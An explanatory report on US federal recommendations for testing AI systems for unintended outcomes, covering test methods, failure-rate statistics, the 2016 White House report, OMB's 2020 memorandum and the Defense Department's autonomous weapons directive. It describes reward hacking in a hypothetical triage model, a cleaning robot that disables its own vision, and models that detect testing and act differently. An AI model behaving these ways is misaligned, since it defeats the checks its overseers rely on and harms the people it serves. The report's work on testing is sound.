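# US federal recommendations on testing AI systems for unintended outcomes

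## Who in the US government recommends AI testing, and what "unintended" means

Since 2012, when the Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomous weapons, US federal bodies have advised, and sometimes required, the makers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) to test their systems for unintended results. No single agency is in charge. The president issues orders, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, turns some of them into instructions for the rest of the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical guidance and houses a centre that tests the most capable models. The Defense Department tests its own weapons. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration decide what evidence manufacturers must provide before selling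 certain products that contain AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, audits the agencies' work.

Many of these documents share a broad definition of AI from section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. This includes chatbots and programs that sort loan applications. President Trump's January 2025 AI order adopts the definition by reference, according to the text reprinted on CounselStack, a site of legal texts.

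### Three meanings of "unintended"

An AI system's behaviour is unintended when it acts in a way its designer or operator did not mean it to. For example, a hospital might use a model to rank emergency department patients by urgency, trained with a scoring rule that rewards short waits for patients marked urgent. The model could easily score well by marking few patients urgent, and especially by leaving out those whose treatment takes long to arrange. Training may well produce a model that does this. The recorded waits would then be short while some of the sickest patients sat in the corridor. Researchers call this kind of unintended behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming.

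Now suppose the scoring rule is sound, but the model learned from ten years of records in which nurses noted fewer symptoms for patients who spoke little English. The model ranks those patients too low, so they wait longer than they should. This harm is an unintended effect because nobody set out to cause it. It can happen without any malfunction, even when the model's average accuracy is high.

Or suppose that a clerk learns which phrases in a patient's notes raise the ranking, and adds them to the records of people with mild complaints so that the hospital can bill insurers for urgent care. This is misuse, and although the clerk intends the harm, the model's maker does not, so the outcome is still unintended from the maker's side. This is one reason federal documents often group misuse with the other problems, and some cover tests for misuse and little else.

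The distinction matters because each problem needs a different test. The gamed ranking looks correct by the model's own score, so a tester has to compare it with an independent judgment of how sick each patient was. To find the under-served group, the tester has to break down the errors by group, which requires knowing who belongs to each one. To test for the fraud, someone has to play the part of the clerk. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the others, so "tested for unintended outcomes" means little unless the outcomes are specified. It is therefore important to establish whether the tests in each federal document described below cover unintended behaviour, unintended effects or misuse.

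Official documents seldom separate these meanings. President Biden's executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines testing by "red teams" in a single sentence that covers discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risks of misuse. Real cases can also overlap. If the gamed ranking harms patients with little English most, it is both unintended behaviour and an unintended effect.

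### The basic kinds of test

Federal documents use the term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) for checks made before and during an AI system's use. Most of these checks belong to one of five kinds.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The hospital might run 3,000 old cases through the model and compare its rankings with those of senior doctors. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and let a buyer compare systems, but they measure only what their designers included, and a model trained on the answers will score too high. Keeping the test data secret helps prevent such inflated scores. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data exclusive to the programme. Benchmarks can also be narrow, such as DualChem, which the company Scale AI made in partnership with NIST's testing centre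 to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

In red-teaming, testers try to make the system fail or behave harmfully. They would give the triage model contradictory notes, or attempt the clerk's fraud themselves. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but not how often it will matter in ordinary use. If an attack fails, the testers may only have run out of time or ideas.

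In a field test, the people who will work with the system try it on the job, for example on two wards for a month, with nurses still making the final decision. This can reveal problems that a set of old cases can't, such as nurses who stop checking the ranking after a quiet week. But field tests are slow, expensive and usually small.

Monitoring takes place after release. The hospital logs the rankings, compares them with what happened to the patients, and looks for drift or for a group that does badly. This evidence comes from real use, but someone may already have been harmed by the time the hospital sees the problem in the log. The hospital will also find nothing if it never records the outcome that matters.

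In an outside audit, people with no stake in the result inspect the data and test records and may rerun the tests. How useful the audit is depends on their access. An auditor who sees only the developer's summary can check little more than whether the summary is consistent.

### Why testing before release is never complete

Testing is difficult partly because of the number of possible inputs. A triage form with twenty yes-or-no entries allows 2^20 combinations, about a million. With free text, a chatbot whose vocabulary has 50,000 word pieces could receive roughly 10^94 different sequences of just twenty pieces. Testers therefore have to sample, and a sample can miss rare failures.

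If a failure has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n. So after 3,000 test cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about one in a thousand. At that rate, a hospital network that sees 100,000 patients a year could still have a hundred failures. The uncertainty is greater for small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the test cases contributes only 30 of them, and 30 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

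All of this assumes that the test cases resemble the cases met in use, and often they don't. The developer may sell the model to a hospital in another city, or a new virus may change which patients arrive. People also adapt to the system; the clerk, for example, has no reason to study the ranking until money depends on it. Some models can detect signs that they are being tested and behave differently. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running code, add a further problem because each action changes the situation for the next. Developers also update their products, so the version in use may never have been tested. More testing before release or use (pre-deployment testing) shrinks some of these gaps but cannot close them, which is the reason for post-deployment monitoring.

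### What force each kind of document has

A recommendation to test AI can appear in a law or in a company's press release. Where it appears determines whether anyone has to follow it and whether it lasts beyond the current president's term.

| Kind of document | Whom it binds | How a new president can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Whomever Congress names in it: agencies, companies or both | Not alone; Congress has to repeal or amend it |
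| Executive order | Officials of the executive branch | By signing another order, on the first day if need be |
| OMB memorandum | Federal agencies | OMB rescinds or replaces it; where a statute calls for such a memorandum, OMB still owes a new one |
| Regulator's rule | The companies or people the agency regulates | The agency normally has to make a new rule, with public comment and reasons that a court can review |
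| Regulator's guidance | Nobody formally, though companies follow it because it shows what the agency will accept | The agency withdraws it, often quickly |
| Voluntary NIST guidance | Nobody, unless a contract, an order or a law makes it a condition | NIST revises or withdraws it |
| Audit framework | Nobody directly; auditors use it to judge agencies | GAO answers to Congress, so a president cannot withdraw its framework |
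| Commission report | Nobody | There is nothing to undo; a president can ignore it |
| Company pledge | The company, by its own word | The White House stops asking for it; the company can also drop it |

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes executive orders as directives from the president to officials within the executive branch, so an order can bind a private company only where a statute gives the president that power. A later president can also rescind an order. Biden signed his on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later, Trump ordered officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order.

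A document's rank also does not determine how much it requires. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) required several agencies to develop, by 1 August 2026, a voluntary framework through which companies could disclose their models to the government. Companies had no duty to use the framework, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order stops short of licensing.

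NIST's guidance is voluntary, but if an agency writes it into a contract, the supplier has to follow it or lose the work. Company pledges, such as the accord that AI companies signed in September 2026, are among the weakest commitments. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reproduces a Deadline headline that calls the accord "morally binding".

### "Super Intelligence" and the testing centre's three names

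On 29 September 2026 Trump signed executive order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), the order covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents from then on, while existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. For the purposes of the order, SI means the same systems that title 15 defines as AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this work was to include whether the new definition should replace the one in the statute.

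The federal government's new name for AI, "superintelligence" (SI), can mislead readers of its guidance on testing. In the industry the word typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, but in a federal document of late 2026 it can mean a program that sorts loan applications. For example, "SI" means AI in the title of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on which NIST asked for comments in November. "Uplift" is what a person can do with a system's help beyond what they could do without it.

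The order binds only the executive branch. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department applied it to emails, speeches and official titles but preserved legal language and historical records. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with an order that keeps "artificial intelligence" in the state's agencies, and Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would not call AI "SI" either. Even within the executive branch, Giella found both terms in December, sometimes on the same page. The sections below use "AI", the term in the statutes and in nearly all the documents they cover.

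The Commerce Department founded NIST's testing centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration, which wanted the centre to prioritise standards and American competitiveness over safety, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Below, "CAISI" refers to the centre under any of the three names unless the date matters.

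The centre evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a part in the administration's plans for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Leadership of this work was unsettled in October 2026. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

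## 2016 to 2020: the first White House report and guidance for regulators

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the first White House report devoted to AI, appeared in October 2016, near the end of Barack Obama's presidency. It makes 23 nonbinding recommendations. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, wrote it after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. In November 2020, under Donald Trump, OMB sent federal regulators a memorandum on AI. Officials in both administrations accepted that AI systems can do things nobody intended. They differed mostly over whether the people who want to use a system or the people who want to restrict it should have to produce evidence.

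### Fairness and safety as one technical problem

The council discussed fairness mainly for software that makes decisions about people, and safety mainly for software that controls machines. It considered the two related at a technical level, because in both cases developers try both to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that gives other people "justified confidence" that unintended failures are unlikely.

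The council's fairness example, which came from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, was used to counter the common belief that an algorithm is biased only if its developers are. In it, a website uses a model to catch people who sign up under false names. Because false names tend to be fanciful, the model learns to distrust any first name that occurs only once in its data. Members of a small ethnic group with its own first names then lose their accounts more often than others. This happens because the group is small, even if the data represent the population perfectly and the developers are free of prejudice.

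On safety, the council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that uses an imaginary cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. It can't ask the owner about every object, so it might throw out a phone with the sweet wrappers. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or clean an office the way it learned to clean a factory floor.

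Grouping these problems under one heading let the council make the same request for evidence to the makers of very different products. But the two faults still need different tests. Testers have to compare the name filter's error rates between ethnic groups, and they have to check the floor themselves instead of relying on the robot.

The council thought much of the difficulty came from moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world", where it meets objects and situations that its designers did not anticipate. Establishing that a car is safe in the open world can take a lot of evidence. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of thumb from the previous section (no failures in n trials means a failure rate below about 3/n), a fleet of automated cars would have to drive some 300 million miles without a death before anyone could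 be 95% confident that it was no worse than human drivers. Data on minor crashes and near misses would help, since these are far more common than deaths, but the car industry had no system like commercial aviation's for sharing such data. The council recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry and researchers to share more safety data.

### The 2016 advice on testing

The council's most concrete advice on testing came from Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. He told one of the workshops that, because AI algorithms are opaque, extensive testing is the most effective way to reduce the risk of unintended outcomes. He said developers should make a long list of possible bad outcomes and create a specialised test to rule out each one. The council gave the example of a photo-captioning model that labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned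 faces "gorilla". The developers had tested the model, and it was accurate on a high percentage of all photos. A separate test of how it labelled human faces, with people checking some of the results, might have caught the error.

Moore's method can only find failures that someone has thought to put on the list. Two of the public comments address this gap. Both are reprinted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI researcher Andrew Critch wanted the machine learning field to adopt a habit from computer security, where teams spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. This is close to what later federal documents call red-teaming. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was more pessimistic, writing that even with a lot of effort, people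 "cannot reliably think of what they've forgotten to think about".

The council described other ways to examine a system. Testers can watch it in real situations, or feed it invented inputs, which the council called black-box testing. For example, they could send a loan program two applications that differ only in the applicant's age. Invented inputs allow many more experiments than real situations do, including cases that might never come up naturally. A developer can also publish some of the technical details so that outsiders can replicate and study the system.

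Two of the 23 recommendations apply this advice to decisions about individuals. Federal agencies that use AI to make decisions with serious consequences for people should take extra care to ensure that the systems work and are fair, "based on evidence-based verification and validation". Agencies that fund similar systems in states and cities should review their grant terms so that the products come with evidence of efficacy and fairness. The workshops had often discussed the risk scores that some judges use for bail and sentencing, after the news organisation ProPublica published evidence of racial bias in one commercial tool. Agencies could have enforced the advice on grants by withholding money, but the council did not specify what results a system needed to achieve under either recommendation or who should run the tests.

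The council also recommended that AI professionals, safety professionals and their professional societies work toward a mature field of AI safety engineering. It wrote that engineering fields typically start with talented amateurs working by intuition, move on to skilled practitioners following rules of thumb, and eventually develop established theory and formal training. It described machine learning in 2016 as often "as much art as science". Machine learning practitioners could learn from the builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants how to manage risk and how to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The council also said that developers should not deploy a system unless they have justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. Outside a few regulated areas, nobody had the job of enforcing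 this standard, although the Defense Department's 2012 directive already required rigorous tests of autonomous weapons.

The companion *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, published under the name of NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, sets priorities for federal research funding and leaves the detailed agendas to the agencies. Its strategy on safety and security calls for better methods of verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, and validation, which establishes that it meets its users' needs. The hospital model in the previous section, which kept recorded waits short by marking few patients urgent, would pass verification but fail validation. The strategy on measurement calls for standards, benchmarks and shared testbeds.

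The plan also says researchers should try to build systems that are verifiably consistent with law, social norms and ethics, which it calls "clearly a very challenging task". One design it describes pairs the working AI with a monitor that judges the legality or ethics of each action. The plan also warns that people may trust a system too much, and recommends training operators in the ways it is likely to fail. Later plans kept this research agenda. *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), published by the White House in the first Trump administration, added an eighth strategy, on partnerships outside the federal government. Under Biden, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reused text from both earlier versions.

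### Regulation in 2016: start from the existing rules

The council was cautious about regulation. Many products that contain AI, such as cars and aircraft, already fall under safety rules, so the council said officials should first ask whether those rules cover the new risk, and adapt them if they do not. Officials should weigh the risks that AI may reduce alongside those it may add. Where a rule would raise costs or slow useful products, they should look for a cheaper version that protects the public equally well. Most commenters on the subject opposed broad regulation of AI. The council agreed that agencies should work through existing law, but it wanted senior technical experts involved.

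This approach sometimes meant restricting a product until there was evidence that it was safe. In August 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration began to allow widespread commercial flights of small drones, but only by day, no higher than 400 feet, within the operator's sight and never over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as experience and data showed how to do so safely.

### General AI as a distant prospect

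In the report's covering letter, John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad intelligence comparable to or above that of humans within 20 years. The council added that, by the consensus of private-sector experts, general AI would not arrive "for at least decades".

This belief reflected its time, but the evidence was mixed even then. The report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with the letter's view that it was very unlikely within 20 years, or by 2036, only four years earlier. The council also asked researchers what might signal that general AI was coming. One answer was transfer learning, for example a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then quickly learns to translate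 Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Ordinary chatbots can now do all of these tasks.

The council argued that the right policies were almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligent AI were justified, so the forecast made little difference to its advice. It recommended that the government deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, fund research on longer-term ones, and watch for milestones in AI progress. The council noted that tracking progress would become harder if competition made companies more secretive.

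Although MIRI was very worried about advanced AI, it called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. MIRI's own submission, by Nate Soares, had also advised against broad regulation. He cited experts' uncertainty and the good that AI could do in the near future, and wanted the effort to go into technical research on safety and control.

Critch's comment casts doubt on whether the same policies would suit both cases. He argued that researchers need a theory of how a superintelligent machine will behave before they run it, "even in testing phases". If he is right, years of testing image classifiers and cars would not be enough preparation, because testing a superintelligent machine could itself be dangerous.

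By contrast, Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, praised the council in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) for ignoring the "Singularity", the idea that AI will surpass humans and supplant them. He wrote that progress toward general AI had been disappointing, with no sign of improvement in the foreseeable future. But he complained that the report left its hardest questions to others. For example, the council recognised that programs based on machine learning can seldom explain their results, but offered no remedy. A doctor who is responsible for a diagnosis can't accept it from a machine without reasons. Explanations also matter for testing, because they give the doctor a chance to catch an error that the tests missed.

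### Trump's 2019 order and the NIST standards plan

Trump signed his first executive order on AI, Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on 11 February 2019. It aims mainly to maintain the country's lead in research and deployment, but also to protect civil liberties, privacy and public trust. The order doesn't require testing, and mostly treats it as something the government should make easier. It told officials to "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment" of AI and to find federal data that developers could use in tests.

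It did set two tasks that affected testing, each due within 180 days. NIST had to write a plan for federal work on technical standards that would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". OMB had to tell agencies how to approach regulating AI.

NIST finished the plan on 9 August 2019, a day early. Under the order, the plan had to identify which standards the government needed most, which standards bodies agencies should join, and where American leadership faced opportunities or obstacles. NIST named nine areas for standards, among them metrics, performance testing, safety, risk management and trustworthiness. The plan was meant to get federal experts onto the committees, mostly run by industry, that write standards, and it set none itself. Standards matter because two laboratories can compare their results only if they measure the same thing in the same way, and in 2019 there was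 little agreement on how to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy. NIST returned to that question in its later risk framework.

OMB took much longer. It published a draft in January 2020 with a notice in the Federal Register, *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020). The final version came out on 17 November 2020, about fifteen months late and two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. Regulators had until 17 May 2021 to submit plans for following it, by which time Joe Biden was in office.

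### The 2020 memorandum to regulators

The memorandum from OMB director Russell Vought, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (M-21-06, 2020), covers AI developed and used outside the federal government. It sets out ten principles for agencies, ranging from public trust to coordination with other agencies.

According to the principle on risk assessment, agencies need not remove every foreseeable risk. They should decide which risks are acceptable, and which could lead to unacceptable harm or to expected costs greater than the expected benefits. They should also compare an AI system with what would happen without it. If the system lowers the existing risk, regulations "presumably should permit" it.

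The result of such a comparison can depend heavily on how people use the system. The council's 2016 report describes a study in which a program looked for cancer in images of lymph node cells. The program alone was wrong in 7.5% of cases and a human pathologist was wrong in 3.5%, but the two together were wrong in 0.5%. By Vought's standard, the program would fail as a replacement for the pathologist but pass as an assistant. He also asked agencies to consider whether AI changes the type of error, which an overall error rate does not show.

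Under the safety principle, agencies should promote AI systems that are "safe, secure, and operate as intended", and encourage developers to consider safety from design through to operation. Most of this short principle covers data security and attacks by people who exploit an AI system or use one maliciously, rather than unintended behaviour. Under the fairness principle, agencies should consider whether AI introduces discrimination and whether it reduces "unlawful, unfair, or otherwise unintended discrimination" compared with existing practice.

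An appendix on how to write rules discusses unintended behaviour in the strict sense. Vought wrote that when people delegate decisions to AI, it may pursue the goals they have defined in ways that diverge from what they originally meant, with unintended consequences for safety, civil rights and other interests. The cleaning robot that switches off its vision would be an example. The appendix recommends a tiered approach, with light rules or none for low-risk uses. For higher-risk uses, agencies should consider whether there are backup systems and how anyone would detect and correct an error. A test plan could usefully address these questions, but the appendix does not recommend one.

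In the best-known passage, Vought told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard", because this would deprive society of the benefits and the United States could lose its lead. Broadly, a precautionary regulator restricts a product until someone has shown that it is safe enough. On a narrow reading, Vought ruled out only standards that nobody can meet, and an agency could still demand a difficult but feasible test. But he did not define "impossibly high", and he used stronger wording against excessive precaution, which agencies "must" avoid, than for safety, which they "should" promote.

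After public comments on Vought's draft of January 2020, the final text adds that narrow, evidence-based rules against specific risks could help American companies compete, which softens the warning a little. It drops a sentence that expressly excluded "strong" or "general" AI as more theoretical, but still focuses on "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specialised tasks. It also drops a reminder that training data must be good enough for the intended use.

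If existing rules suffice, or the benefits of a new one do not justify its costs, an agency can do nothing or choose an alternative to regulation. It can publish guidance for its sector, including frameworks for testing and deployment. It can run a pilot programme that waives a rule for a particular AI application and collect data on the results. It can also rely on standards agreed by companies and other interested parties, with private bodies checking that products meet them. Vought wanted agencies to consider such private checks before proposing rules. The final version adds voluntary frameworks, including ones for risk management, to the draft's list of options.

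### What changed between 2016 and 2020

The council wrote for agencies, companies and universities, while Vought wrote only for agencies that might regulate others. Because the two documents have different purposes, some of the differences between them are weak evidence of a difference in policy.

| Question | 2016 report | 2020 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind anyone? | No | It instructs agencies, within existing law; companies get no new duties |
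| How should officials judge risk? | Weigh the risks AI reduces as well as those it adds | The same, with a presumption in favour of AI that lowers risk |
| When should they write new rules? | When existing rules do not cover the risk | Only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary |
| What about unintended behaviour? | A main theme, with examples and test methods | A paragraph in an appendix |
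| What about unintended discrimination? | Ask for evidence of fairness in systems that decide about individuals | Consider it, and consider whether AI reduces it |
| Who should test? | Developers, and agencies that use or pay for AI | Mostly companies and private bodies, voluntarily |
| What about general AI? | Unlikely for decades, but watch for milestones | Outside the focus |

The 2020 memorandum kept the comparison with existing risks, the preference for flexible rules that set a level of performance, the aim of avoiding unnecessary cost, and the reliance on voluntary standards. It left out Moore's list of bad outcomes and the goal of building a discipline of safety engineering. It also omitted the council's advice on agencies' own systems, but government use was outside its scope, and Trump covered that in Executive Order 13960 in December 2020.

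The clearest change is in the burden of proof. In 2016 the council wanted developers to have justified confidence in a system before they deployed it. The people who built or used the system were to provide the evidence, although the council did not propose a general law requiring this and was also cautious about regulation. In 2020 the agency had to identify a problem, explain why federal regulation was needed, and estimate the costs and benefits of the alternatives. American regulators already had to do much of this under a 1993 executive order. Vought applied it to AI and added the warning about precaution.

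*New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, welcomed the focus on risk and on particular sectors. But it objected that the ten principles worked as a checklist that agencies had to complete before they could make any new rule. That reading is slightly inaccurate, because the sentence it quotes refers back to the section on innovation and growth, and the principles also apply to voluntary measures. The practical worry remains, though, because an agency that wanted to regulate had to meet several requirements, nearly all of which it could avoid by doing nothing.

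### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

One argument for waiting to regulate is that early rules could delay technology that saves lives. The council expected automated cars to eventually become safer than human drivers, and thought they might someday prevent most of the tens of thousands of deaths on American roads each year. If so, a rule that keeps a safe system off the road for a year would lead to deaths the system could have prevented. Those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have survived. Early rules may also set the wrong requirements. Vought argued that detailed technical specifications would usually fail because AI changes so quickly, and that badly designed rules can protect established companies from new competitors.

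In a 2016 comment to the White House, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, wrote that officials should not describe runaway AI as a known risk while nobody could quantify it. He thought private developers were already ahead of the government on such questions.

The main problem with waiting is that evidence of harm may not emerge unless someone looks for it, so a lack of proven harm is weak evidence that a product is harmless. A person whose unusual name triggers Hardt's filter sees only that her account is closed, not how often the same thing happens to other people. The regulator doesn't know either unless someone compares the groups. Brookings argued that, without updated rules and enforcement, companies could easily use algorithms to get around the law. It cited a housing regulation that it said made it impossible for plaintiffs to prove that an algorithm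 had discriminated against them.

Harm can also come too quickly for a later rule to help. Stephen Smith, who commented for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, noted that autonomous systems can make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people can monitor. He cited high-speed trading and suggested that the government consider limits on speed and scale in some settings. But he also opposed curbs on AI research based on "false perceptions of threat".

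The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose that each use of a product brings a benefit worth $2, and each failure does $1 million of damage. The product is worth having if it fails less than twice in a million uses. The developer has run 100,000 tests without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about three in 100,000, so the expected damage is between zero and about $30 per use. Neither the regulator nor the developer can show whether the product does more good than harm. The product therefore goes on sale if the regulator has the burden of proof, but if the developer has it, the product has to wait until about 1.5 million tests have been run without a failure.

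Neither rule is right for every product. Waiting makes sense when failures are visible, limited and easy to reverse, as with a program that recommends films. It is much harder to defend when failures are hidden or irreversible, or when one fault affects millions of people at once. A regulator can also require tests and incident reports without restricting sales. This puts some burden on companies, but it produces evidence that both sides would need. Vought's pilot programmes partly do this, since an agency can collect data in return for waiving a rule. But they are voluntary, and a company that expects bad results has little reason to join.

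The argument continued in Trump's second term. In a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described Biden's AI policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and presented removing it as a way to keep the country's lead.

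## Military AI, 2012 to 2026: testing for unintended engagements

The Defense Department put the burden of proof on the people who build autonomous weapons four years before the first White House report on AI. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), took effect on 21 November 2012, and a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced it in January 2023. The directive binds every part of the department, including the armed services, and affects contractors through what the services agree to buy.

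The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The rules are meant to minimise failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A missile that hits the wrong aircraft would count, as would one that hits the right building but kills too many people nearby. Possible causes of failure include enemies jamming, deceiving or hacking the weapon, so testers have to consider these too.

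The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in the department's policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

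### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Unintended engagements had already occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, and the battery received no friendly identification signal from it. The operators had very little time and accepted the classification. A British board of inquiry later found, among other causes, that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the battery's operators mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

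A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over about 60 Patriot units during the war, which gave the units millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If a system wrongly fires once in a million observations, two million observations will produce two shoot-downs on average. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three million trials without a wrongful firing to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, and no firing range could supply that many.

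More testing alone would not have been enough. The task force noted that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and that nobody had properly fixed it.

The directive doesn't mention the Patriot. But Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, discusses the shoot-downs at length in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The drafters also had a bureaucratic motive, since people in the department were unsure which autonomous weapons they were allowed to develop.

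### What the directive requires

Developers start with verification and validation of the hardware and software. They then carry out developmental tests, which engineers use to find faults while building the weapon, and operational tests, in which troops use it under conditions close to combat. The tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. They must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but the directive doesn't explain how to look for such behaviour.

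Some of the requirements are easy to test. A weapon has to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or request operator input. For a drone assigned to search a valley for 20 minutes, testers could cut the radio link in the nineteenth minute, or move the target out of the valley, and see whether the drone breaks off.

The directive treats a weapon as having a set of operating states and a "state transition matrix" that describes how it can move between them. A change to the matrix may require another operational test of the whole system. Suppose a drone can patrol, track, attack or return, and must track before it attacks. A software update that lets it go straight from patrol to attack changes the matrix, even if each state works as before.

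Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. At the first review, the officials check that adequate test plans exist. At the second, they check the tests, which must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later.

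Many weapons are exempt from this review, including systems that defend a staffed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The Patriot, the case that best illustrates the danger, would probably not need the extra approval, though the testing rules would still apply to it.

The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing.

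### What changed in 2023

*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the revision as the first major update since 2012. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review and a working group to prepare the paperwork. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits, and Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told the publication that the approval requirements had not changed. Several wording changes do matter for testing.

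| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What testing should achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Meaning of minimising failures | Not defined | Reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives |
| New operating states | Further testing is compulsory | Further testing as the operational test director directs |
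| Monitoring after fielding | No specific duty | The service that owns the weapon watches for changes that call for more tests |
| AI components | No separate tests | Test that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception, though another section still requires a legal review |

"Sufficient confidence" is a more realistic standard than "ensure", because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave. But the directive gives no figure for confidence or acceptable risk, so two programmes could both follow it and accept failure rates that differ a hundredfold. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

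The 2023 text also drops an explicit 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must be designed not to start choosing their own targets if they lose communications. The general requirement to stay within the operator's intentions still partly covers this case.

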